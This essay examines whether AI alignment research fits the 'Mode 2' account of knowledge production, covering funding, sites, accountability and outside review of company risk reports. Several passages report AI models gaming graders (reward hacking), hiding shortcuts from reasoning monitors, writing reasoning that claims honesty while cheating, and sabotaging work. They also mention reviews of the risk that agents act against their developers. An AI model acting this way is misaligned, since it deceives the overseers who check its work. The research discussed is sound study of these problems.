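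Academics and companies worked quite differently. About 23 per cent of the academic papers reached full publication, compared with 5 per cent of the companies' papers. Companies put more effort into making their code usable, and more people shared in writing it. Purely academic papers received more citations than purely industrial ones, while the companies' code was more popular with other programmers. Mixed teams did well on both measures, but they chose a narrower range of topics, as companies did, and took fewer papers to full publication than academics working alone. Houssard concluded that one can't call Mode 2 a reality in AI, and that any convergence is happening in mixed teams, largely toward industry's way of working.

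The comparison can't show that a company partner changes how academics work, because companies may choose academics who already study the topics they care about and already attract attention. The test is also stricter than the thesis requires, since Gibbons and colleagues didn't claim that every site would come to share the same norms. Houssard's results are better evidence against the later suggestion that science and the economy have become indistinguishable than against the five attributes.

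In *Adapting to LLMs*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied 7,106 researchers who had published on large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. For each researcher, they compared one of these papers with the same person's most similar paper from the five years before 2023. They had a language model classify each paper's abstract as Mode 1 or Mode 2, separately for every attribute.

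Most scores rose, but they remained far apart. Among researchers from outside computer science, 81 per cent of the papers on language models counted as Mode 2 for their context of application, 68 per cent for accountability, 35 per cent for diversity of sites, 32 per cent for transdisciplinarity and only 16 per cent for quality control. So at most 16 per cent of these papers could have had all five attributes. Among AI specialists, the score for quality control rose from 15 to 27 per cent. Xu and colleagues say this score rose more among the outsiders, but by their own figures it rose more among the specialists.

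The scoring method probably exaggerates the shift. Xu and colleagues gave the classifier worked examples in which an older paper counted as Mode 1 and a paper on language models by the same author counted mostly as Mode 2. These examples may have taught the classifier to treat language models as a sign of Mode 2. Abstracts also rarely mention who chose the problem or who judged the answer. One worked example counted as having new quality control because it argued that language models should treat minorities fairly, but that argument is about models, not about who reviewed the paper.

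Neither study separates alignment from the rest of AI, so the case for calling it Mode 2 depends on other evidence about each attribute.

### Problems that arise in training

Alignment researchers at companies often find their research problems while building the systems they study. Developers train language models partly by giving them tasks, such as repairing a program, and rewarding them based on an automatic grader's score. Models sometimes find ways to earn the score without doing the task, for instance by writing code that passes the grader's tests and does nothing else. Researchers call this reward hacking. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, so a developer can often catch reward hacking by reading that reasoning.

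*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. The model could avoid the penalty by taking fewer shortcuts or by mentioning them less. Its open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61 per cent, while the share of its shortcuts that it did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

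Signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions also increased by 26 per cent, according to a passage from Google's longer safety report quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). If these signs are a fair guide to actual shortcuts, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start of training, of which the model left about 11 unmentioned, there were 126 at the end, of which it left about 46 unmentioned. In a comparable run without the penalty on the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, so the penalty probably caused the drop in mentions.

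This case has a clear context of application. The problem came up during training, nobody could have measured it without such a run, and Google cites the result as a reason not to penalise what its models write in their reasoning. As with the hypersonic aircraft in the 1994 book, finding the problem was part of the work. However, the run was small and was not part of any model Google released.

Research can also influence decisions about releasing a model. Anthropic's 2025 report on Claude Opus 4 was its first to include a detailed alignment assessment. The company said the testing in the report had informed its decision to release the model under stricter safeguards than those for the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.

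Some alignment research is further from any application. The Transformer article *The perils of AI safety's insularity* traces the field to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute about 25 years ago, and to a 2003 philosophy paper in which Nick Bostrom imagined a machine that maximises the number of paperclips. Neither had a system to test. Their work had a practical purpose but hardly a context of application, because there was nobody yet to negotiate with over it.

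### Safety, ethics and the disciplines

Evidence on transdisciplinarity is less direct. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller studied how often the AI safety and AI ethics communities work together. The safety community mostly studies how to keep capable systems under control, while the ethics community mostly studies present harms such as discrimination. Roytburg and Miller used keyword lists and then a language model to select 6,442 relevant papers from 102,329 at 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. Of the selected papers, 44.6 per cent matched only safety keywords, 45.9 per cent only ethics keywords and 9.5 per cent both.

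They found that 83.1 per cent of collaborations were between authors from the same community. The figure was 73.5 per cent for collaborations involving a safety researcher and 68.2 per cent for those involving an ethics researcher. These three percentages are exactly consistent with a calculation that has only two groups of authors. But the network included only authors with at least two papers, and 51 per cent of them had matched keywords from both communities. The calculation must therefore leave these authors out or assign each of them to one side, and either choice makes the communities look more separate than they are.

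The separation still seems to be real. If the researchers in the calculation had chosen co-authors without regard to community, only about 51 per cent of collaborations would have been within the same community. The gap is smaller by another measure. Chains of up to five co-authorships connected 16.9 per cent of possible pairs of safety and ethics researchers, compared with 21.5 per cent when Roytburg and Miller assigned the labels at random.

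They also emphasise that the connection between the communities depends heavily on a few people. The best-connected 1 per cent of authors lie on 58.0 per cent of the shortest paths between safety and ethics. But with random labels the figure was still 52.9 per cent. Most of the concentration therefore comes from the shape of the whole network, in which a few prolific authors have worked with many others, and little of it is specific to safety and ethics.

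The study measures collaboration between research communities rather than between disciplines. It would count a paper by two computer scientists as bridging the divide if one worked on control and the other on fairness, but it would not count a paper on deceptive AI by a philosopher and an engineer. The 12 conferences it covers all deal with machine learning, natural language processing or AI ethics and security, so it would also miss a collaboration published in a philosophy journal.

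Alignment researchers have something like the shared framework that transdisciplinarity requires. For example, they developed the concept of reward hacking around a problem, and it doesn't belong to philosophy, statistics or psychology. It is less clear whether people from those fields helped to build the framework. According to Transformer, researchers in natural language processing complain that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside a model, don't engage with mainstream academic venues and tend to reinvent existing methods. If this is common, parts of alignment research are developing separately from the neighbouring disciplines rather than through joint work with them.

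### Who does the research and who pays

Alignment research takes place at many kinds of site. Transformer describes a shift from universities towards AI companies and towards non-profits, such as Apollo Research and Redwood Research, that have more money than academics and can move faster. Universities still do some of it, for instance at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence, and governments have set up their own institutes.

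There seems to be no reliable count of alignment papers by sector. Houssard's figures don't provide one, partly because they cover other parts of AI and partly because "academic" there includes non-profit and government researchers. That grouping may not matter much for most of AI, but in alignment it would put Redwood Research and a government laboratory in the same category as a university department. One could sort Roytburg and Miller's safety papers by author affiliation, but that would leave out preprints, forum posts and most company reports, so it would probably understate the part that companies and non-profits play.

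People move between these organisations in much the way the 1994 book describes. For example, the founder of METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, and several of its researchers came from leading AI companies. METR began as a project of the Alignment Research Center, whose founder, Paul Christiano, had worked at OpenAI and later became head of safety at a US government centre for AI standards. Knowledge gained at one site can therefore reach the others without anyone publishing it.

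The organisations are more varied than their locations and funding sources. Many of the researchers live in London or the San Francisco Bay Area, and Transformer reports that they often share offices, friends and partners. US federal agencies have shown little interest in funding alignment research, so most non-profits depend on donors with ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with a given amount of money. The largest of these donors, Coefficient Giving, has committed more than $205 million to work on advanced AI since January 2024. The Transformer article's criticism of this arrangement is a little more credible because Coefficient Giving is also the publication's main funder.

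A donor with firm views about which risks matter most could therefore influence a university group, a training programme and a non-profit at the same time. These diverse sites might then choose similar problems.

### To whom the researchers answer

Researchers at companies answer first to their employers. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff searched papers for unflattering implications before the company allowed publication. Most comments from outside the research team were about appearances, not the quality of the work. The same person said these reviews also affected which projects people took on, since few want to spend months on a paper they may never be able to publish. One person's account isn't enough to establish how common this is, and practices differ between companies.

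Researchers at non-profits answer mainly to their donors, and academics to the specialists who judge their papers and grants. Researchers at a government institute answer to the electorate through ministers, which is probably the closest any of these groups comes to public accountability.

Companies have created some formal checks. Anthropic publishes periodic reports on the risks of its models, and it has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company and can appoint some of its directors. The trust may ask for an outside review of a risk report. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out that the trust had not requested one for the August 2026 report and recommends that it do so next time. Anthropic's policy on such reviews is rather vague. Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company promises to "work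 towards a practice of" seeking them.

None of these arrangements gives a formal role to the people the technology might affect. No one in the position of the farmers with polluted wells is on the team that decides whether an AI company studies hidden shortcuts, discrimination, or something else. Users can complain or switch to another product, but only after the company has built the technology.

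Alignment research is reflexive in some respects. Many researchers chose the field because they worry about what AI could do to society, and they publicly debate the consequences of their own work. But reflexivity also requires seeing a problem from other people's standpoints, which may be hard for a community whose members share friends, funders and assumptions.

Transformer describes a paper that raised this concern about research on scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues aims its developers didn't intend. The paper compares this research with attempts to teach language to apes about fifty years ago, when hopeful researchers read too much into what the animals did. It also points out that a small, overlapping group writes most of the papers on scheming, and that its members already expect very powerful AI soon. This suggests that researchers can care about the consequences of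 their work and still see them from only one side, though it doesn't show that their findings are wrong.

### How others check the work

Alignment researchers can still use academic peer review, but many find it too slow. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, a long time in a field that changes so quickly. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, listed other reasons that people outside universities gave for not submitting to academic venues: everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, they didn't know how to write such papers, and they were too busy.

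Many alignment researchers post their results on the online forum LessWrong or its more selective offshoot, the Alignment Forum. Discussion there can be quick and detailed. Google published its findings about hidden shortcuts on 13 October 2026, and Cheng was discussing the relevant passage on LessWrong within days. However, the forums resemble Mode 1 more than they might seem to, because a researcher who wants to join the Alignment Forum needs more than a job in alignment and has to earn the trust of existing members, mainly by posting good work on LessWrong.

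Forums also carry replications. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, researchers at the British government's AI Security Institute repeated a study by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic. That study had found that models that learned to cheat on programming tasks also began to behave badly in unrelated situations, for instance by sabotaging work. The institute's team used models and training environments that anyone can download. Its models consistently learned to cheat, but the wider bad behaviour appeared in only some tests. It also found that a common training penalty, which discourages a model from drifting too far from its original behaviour, led the model to cheat while its written reasoning described an honest attempt.

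This is ordinary scientific checking by specialists, and it worked quite well. But Anthropic used its own models and real training environments, so outsiders can't tell whether the weaker result means that the original finding was fragile or Anthropic's models were too different.

Company reports are a third way of presenting results. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has sections on misuse, loss of control and alignment, along with several on tests by outsiders. Such a report contains far more detail than most journal articles, and it can come out at the same time as the model it describes. But the company writes it and decides what goes in, and no editor can reject it.

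Outside review of such reports comes closest to a new form of quality control. In early 2026, METR examined the risk that AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI would act against their developers. The companies let METR test internal models and read the models' reasoning. They could decide which confidential evidence METR disclosed, but METR reports that they had no editorial control over its conclusions. The companies removed almost nothing important to those conclusions from the public version, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

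In a later, less open review, METR spent eleven weeks between August and October 2026 studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's staff conducted about fifteen interviews, examined internal data and accepted no payment. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but said a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 would not surprise them.

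METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the reviewers had found most informative. Anthropic said it had removed confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR had the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it could freely share its main conclusions about risk.

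The company's reason may well be sincere, since publishing a way to speed up AI research could make the risks worse. But METR acknowledges that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to trust its judgement where another reviewer might have reached a different conclusion. AP (2026) reported the headline estimate the same day, but the public could not see most of the evidence for it.

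This kind of access does give reviewers some influence. In May 2026, METR (2026) published a review of part of Anthropic's February risk report, and expected the company to revise the public version in the ways its updated review anticipated. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the August report, agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but suggested that those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Journal referees seldom disagree with an author so publicly.

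These reviews concern risk, and the November assessment dealt more with the speed of AI development than with alignment. The reviews add a practical test, since reviewers must judge whether a company's precautions are good enough as well as whether its methods are sound. But the reviewers are still specialists, many with experience at the same companies, and they see confidential evidence only with the company's permission.

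The table rates alignment research on each attribute. Reflexivity and accountability have separate rows because the evidence for them is so different.

| Attribute | Fit | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Context of application | Strong | Many problems arise in training and releasing real models, though some theoretical work has no system to study |
| Transdisciplinarity | Partial | The field has concepts of its own, but limited collaboration with AI ethics and some neighbouring fields |
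| Diversity of sites | Strong | Companies, non-profits, universities and governments all take part, though a few cities and donors dominate |
| Reflexivity | Partial | Concern about consequences motivates many researchers, but they share many assumptions |
| Social accountability | Weak | Most researchers answer to employers, donors or peers, and the public has no formal role |
| New quality control | Partial | Outside reviewers assess practical risks, but they are specialists and companies control the evidence |

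## Whether the criticisms apply to alignment research

Calling alignment research Mode 2 may mean only that it has most of the five attributes. But the label can also suggest that this is a new kind of research, that companies have taken it over from universities, and that it is accountable to the people it affects. The critics of the 1994 book haven't addressed alignment, so one has to infer most of what they would say from work on other subjects.

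### Older research with the same features

The worry behind alignment research is much older than the field. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* traces it to a 1960 essay in which the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that increasingly capable machines might dominate people.

Wiener's wartime research is a closer precedent than his warning. In the early 1940s he and the engineer Julian Bigelow tried to build a device that would predict where an aircraft would be when a shell reached it. This led them and the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth to a theory of feedback that covered both machines and animals. The work began in a context of application and produced a framework that belonged to no single discipline. Its sponsors also judged it by practical criteria and dropped the device because simpler ones worked almost as well.

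The American military later paid for much of the early research on AI. In 1971 the Defense Department's research agency, ARPA, began a five-year programme to get computers to understand speech, with teams at universities, companies and a non-profit institute. Their systems had to handle a vocabulary of about 1,000 words with few errors, and one from Carnegie Mellon University met that goal in 1976.

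Safety engineering is even closer to alignment research, because it also tries to stop systems from doing harm. In the early 1960s, engineers at Bell Laboratories developed the fault tree while working on the launch controls of the Minuteman nuclear missile. A fault tree is a diagram that works backwards from an accident to the combinations of failures that could cause it. Boeing took up the method, and the nuclear industry later applied it to reactors. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, point out that some AI research already counts as safety engineering. For instance, studying how a badly specified reward makes a system misbehave is a way of identifying a hazard.

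These precedents weaken the claim that alignment is a new way of doing research. They are consistent with calling it Mode 2, because Gibbons and colleagues dated Mode 2 to the decades after the Second World War, when most of this earlier work took place. The precedents also share alignment's main gap, since the people who lived near Minuteman silos had no say in how safe the missiles had to be.

The earliest alignment research fits the label less well than these precedents do. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute worked on mathematical questions such as how an ideal reasoner should assign probabilities to theorems it hasn't yet proved. This work was close to Mode 1, except that it was done outside universities, because there was no system to test and only a small group of specialists to judge the results.

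By 2003, Nowotny and colleagues thought the phrase "context of application" could be misleading, because it suggested that people can predict how research will be used. They wanted researchers to consider a wider "context of implication" too, and to anticipate consequences that nobody can yet know. This describes the early alignment theorists quite well. But if this attribute of Mode 2 covers both a training run at Google and a theorem about machines that don't exist, it is hard to think of research on any serious problem that it would exclude.

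### Whether companies have displaced universities

Companies build the most capable models, but they did not displace universities in alignment research, because universities never led that field. It began largely at a non-profit. Universities did once lead machine learning, having laid its foundations. Transformer points out that a university could in theory have made the breakthrough that led to GPT, since training a language model then took only a handful of specialised chips, but OpenAI made it in 2018.

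Universities may even be playing a larger role in alignment research. Valenzuela and Harding (2024), in *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety*, summarise a talk by Shazeda Ahmed, who studies the AI safety community. According to Ahmed, AI companies and non-profits funded by effective altruists produce much of the research, but increasingly in collaboration with academics. That would resemble the Canadian publication counts, in which universities remained central.

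Two results from 2023 suggest that universities have become dependent on companies in some areas of alignment research but have not been displaced. To study whether people could one day supervise systems more capable than themselves, researchers at OpenAI used a much weaker model in place of the human supervisors. They trained GPT-4 on the weaker model's feedback, and under some conditions GPT-4 outperformed it. Outsiders could not have done that experiment, because they had no way to retrain GPT-4 on such feedback. Researchers at Stanford published direct preference optimisation, a simpler way of training a model on people's preferences between answers, which developers soon adopted widely. Academics can evidently compete when a small model is enough to test an idea, but they need a company's permission when the question concerns the largest models. This is an inference from two examples,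 but it suggests that counting alignment papers by sector would miss the more important change in who can study which questions.

### Application without accountability

Alignment research has a strong context of application but weak accountability to the public. Gibbons and colleagues expected a context of application to encourage accountability. They could reply that not every case of Mode 2 has all the attributes. But that would make the label much less useful, since its purpose is to let people infer attributes they haven't checked from ones they have. An official who knows that companies do alignment research to solve practical problems, and hears it called Mode 2, might reasonably assume that the public has some control over it.

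Accountability may only be delayed. *The Conscience Fallacy* (Singhal, 2026) describes several laws that might bring it about. California requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and follow them, and the European Union requires providers of the most capable models to assess systemic risks and report serious incidents. However, Singhal objects that developers write the thresholds by which others judge them. Meta, for example, promises to proceed only if catastrophic risks are "within acceptable levels", but Meta decides what is acceptable. The international standard for safety instead defines tolerable risk by the current values of society.

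Singhal slightly overstates the contrast, because a published promise gives critics something to quote, and a law that enforces it gives officials some power over the company. But these laws mostly concern how a company handles its models, so a company could comply with all of them and still choose its research topics without consulting anyone.

Companies have also asked the public what rules models should follow. Valenzuela and Harding describe a project in which Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project consulted a representative sample of about 1,000 Americans on a "constitution", the list of principles that a model uses to judge answers during training. Participants voted on rules and proposed new ones, and the researchers kept those with enough support. A model trained on this list performed as well as one trained on Anthropic's own, and was slightly less biased on a standard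 test. Google DeepMind held focus groups with people from marginalised communities, whose rules also differed from the developers'.

These participants had more influence than most of the public over what counts as good behaviour in a model. But the companies ran both projects and could ignore the results. Weingart describes even the most advanced exercises in public participation as carefully staged events with no institutional connection to democratic decision-making. That description seems to fit these two projects, although they may be useful practice for something more binding.

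One field can't refute the claim that the attributes tend to occur together, but alignment is an awkward case for it.

### Weingart's narrower account

Weingart found close matches to Mode 2 only in fields tied to public policy, such as environmental and risk research. Alignment research looks like another such field. Weingart argues that research on potential dangers drives all debates about the risks of new technologies, and alignment researchers helped start the debate about AI. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, by Ahmed and colleagues, says that talk of existential risk from AI has led policy-makers in America and Europe to seek solutions from the community that raised it. German climate researchers gained their commission and institutes in much the same way.

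Weingart also expects politicians to redirect the experts they depend on. Singhal notes that in 2025 Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and refocused it on national security and crime. Like the German minister who reorganised the biosafety commission, the British government changed a scientific body's remit but kept its reputation. This parallel is an inference, and an incomplete one, because the institute still does some alignment research.

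The history of alignment research fits Weingart's account less well. He thought that new fields begin with public alarm and then become more abstract and less relevant to the original problem. Alignment research has instead moved from proving theorems to training models. Much of it also depends more on commerce than on policy. Google, for example, had commercial reasons to find out why its model was hiding shortcuts, even if no government ministry was interested.

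Different attributes of alignment research probably have different causes, though nobody has tested this. Weingart's account explains the outside reviews of risk reports fairly well, because governments and the public want to know whether the models are dangerous. Competition between companies better explains the context of application. Neither explanation requires research in general to be changing. Even a perfect match between alignment research and Mode 2 would be weak evidence for the general thesis, since Weingart would expect a match in a field like this.

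The older finalization thesis raises a different doubt, because it holds that outside demands tend to harm a field still looking for its basic theory. Dung notes in *Values in science and AI alignment research* that people often call alignment "pre-paradigmatic", meaning that it lacks agreed theories, methods and concepts. If they are right, pressure to fix the next model could be drawing researchers away from questions that matter more in the long run. But practical work has also produced findings that theorists would have struggled to reach alone. Dung also thinks parts of the experimental work are already unified enough for philosophers of science to study.

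### Who would gain from the label

Several groups would benefit if people saw alignment research as Mode 2. Companies could argue that the research belongs where the models are. Donors could point to the diversity of sites to justify funding non-profits instead of university departments, and state institutes could claim authority to judge whether a model is safe enough. Scholars of ethics, law or sociology could say that a transdisciplinary field has to include them. This list is inferred from what each group does and wants, and none seems to have used the label much.

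They would also want different things from it, as supporters of the thesis in South Africa did. Weingart thinks "socially robust knowledge" is popular because its vagueness creates the illusion that one can resolve the conflict between expertise and democracy. The term "Mode 2" could create the same illusion about alignment research. A company and its critics might agree that the research should be Mode 2 without agreeing on who may stop a project.

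People who want a broader field have mostly not used the Mode 2 label. Stanford's McCoy Family Center for Ethics in Society published *Toward a More Expansive Perspective on AI Safety* about the workshop at which Ahmed spoke. It begins by describing a field with plenty of media attention and corporate and government funding, and ends with participants planning events to develop a multidisciplinary subfield that studies AI together with the institutions around it. The title makes the aim clear, so readers are unlikely to mistake the recommendation for a finding, but the organisers work in the area they want to expand. *On the importance of AI research beyond disciplines* cites the 1994 book when discussing terms, but deliberately uses "interdisciplinary" instead of "transdisciplinary".

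Ahmed and colleagues instead describe AI safety as an epistemic community, a group with shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge. In their account, ideas from effective altruism, longtermism (which gives great weight to the far future) and the study of existential risk brought its members together. The community sustains itself through online forums and career advice, forecasts about AI, research, and prize competitions. Valenzuela and Harding add that the forecasts help recruit researchers, especially when AI advances faster than the forecasters expected.

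Gibbons and colleagues would take the spread of these researchers across companies, universities and policy organisations as a sign that research has opened up. Ahmed and colleagues think it ensures that one community keeps its influence over how everyone discusses AI. Deciding between these readings would require finding out whether people at different sites judge research differently. If a company researcher, a donor and an official all find the same arguments convincing, the field has a single set of standards despite its many sites.

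Ahmed and colleagues may exaggerate the unity of the field, because people who share these ideas are easiest to find on forums and in prize competitions. They could easily miss a professor who studies attacks on language models but never reads LessWrong. Their account isn't neutral either, since they want readers to understand the community in order to evaluate its claims. But it doesn't depend on disliking the community. Ahmed told the workshop that AI ethics researchers could learn from how the community organises itself.

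Their paper also suggests a loop like the one in Godin's argument about performative history. It describes a hypothetical student who reads about the dangers of AI, finds like-minded people online, and takes a job at a company that builds language models. If many students do this, forecasts of powerful AI may help bring it about. That last step is an inference, and the example doesn't show how often students follow this path.

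### Definitions that recommend

How closely alignment research matches Mode 2 depends partly on how it is defined. Harding and Kirk-Giannini compare three definitions of AI safety, the broader field to which alignment belongs. The broadest covers any project that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems, including work on bias and privacy. The second restricts the field mainly to catastrophic risks from future systems. The third treats it as a branch of safety engineering, which leaves out philosophical arguments about what advanced AI might do.

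Harding and Kirk-Giannini say that many researchers would accept the broadest definition of the field if asked, but often act as if it were narrower. They then explicitly move from description to asking which definition would be best, and say that a good one should explain what unites the field and help to reduce harm. They choose the broadest, and conclude that researchers on social harms and on catastrophic risks should work together more closely.

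Gibbons and colleagues could have avoided some of the criticism by doing this. Readers can see where the recommendation begins and what would count against it. For example, they could accept that the broad definition unites the field but doubt that it reduces harm, since it might spread a limited budget more thinly.

How AI safety is defined also affects how closely it matches Mode 2. Adopting the broadest definition would count more lawyers and sociologists as part of the field and make it look more transdisciplinary, even if no researcher changed how they worked. Anyone who reports that the field is becoming more like Mode 2 should therefore keep the definition fixed.

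### Values inside the findings

In alignment research, recommendations can enter the results as well as descriptions of the field. Dung borrows the philosopher Anna Alexandrova's idea of a mixed claim, an empirical claim in which at least one term depends on a value judgement. "This training made the model more helpful" is a mixed claim. In an influential 2022 study, researchers at Anthropic let paid raters decide which answers were helpful and harmless. Someone who values long, careful answers more than the raters did could examine the same model and conclude that the training had worked less well.

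Values also affect how much evidence researchers should demand. Suppose that calling a misaligned model aligned is $a$ times as bad as the opposite mistake. To minimise expected harm, researchers should call the model aligned only if the probability that it is aligned exceeds

$$\frac{a}{a+1}$$

The threshold is 50 per cent if the two mistakes are equally bad and about 95 per cent if the first is 20 times worse. Two teams could agree that the probability is 90 per cent and still announce opposite conclusions because they used different thresholds.

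The Mode 2 thesis is most likely to be right about knowledge itself when it is applied to mixed claims. Users may have some special authority over whether an answer is helpful or demeaning, whereas farmers have none over how much nitrate a fallow field leaks. If users do have this authority, outsiders can help determine whether a finding about alignment is true, as well as whether it is useful. This connection to Mode 2 is an inference from the argument about mixed claims, and Dung doesn't make it.

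One could object that researchers can remove the value judgement by reporting that a model is "helpful according to these raters", which is an empirical claim. Dung replies that they don't do this consistently, and that none of the abstracts of the experimental studies in the paper's overview identifies any assumption as ethical. The sample is small, and Dung acknowledges that only a comprehensive review could show how common the practice is. The Anthropic researchers did write that ethical, legal and cultural expertise would help decide how a model should behave.

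Dung recommends that researchers state their values openly, invite criticism from ethicists and panels of citizens, and give more power to people without strong commercial interests. The panels would inform research without controlling it, because Dung thinks private citizens should have some freedom to pursue their own ideas of how to improve the world. Several of these proposals resemble attributes of Mode 2, including some of its main ones, and Dung makes them because the field does not have enough of these attributes. This is a difficulty for the claim that alignment research is already Mode 2.

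### The label as a checklist

The best defence of the label uses the five attributes as questions to ask about any field and drops the claim that alignment research belongs to a distinct mode. A plain description of alignment research would probably mention the companies, non-profits and forums, because they are visible, but could easily omit that the people affected have no formal role. Someone who works through the questions has to look for what is missing, and can then compare alignment with climate research, drug trials, or alignment itself in five years' time.

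Such comparisons are more useful if people decide beforehand what would change an answer. The table suggests some possibilities for alignment.

| Question | What would change the present answer |
|---|---|
| Where do the problems come from? | Most researchers work on questions that no developer, user or regulator has raised |
| Do several disciplines build a shared framework? | Philosophers, psychologists and lawyers regularly help to design the experiments |
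| Where can people do the research? | Companies stop letting outsiders study their best models |
| To whom do researchers answer? | A regulator or citizens' panel can redirect a project |
| Who judges the results? | Outside reviewers can publish their evidence even if the company objects |

Because the five attributes leave out power, the checklist also needs a question about who controls the models, the money and the evidence.

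The checklist doesn't explain why alignment research has some attributes and lacks others, or predict which it will acquire. The name "Mode 2" is also unnecessary. Someone who has answered the questions can report that the research deals with practical problems, is done at many kinds of organisation and gives the public little say. Calling it Mode 2 would add no facts, and might suggest that public accountability will arrive without anyone having to demand it.
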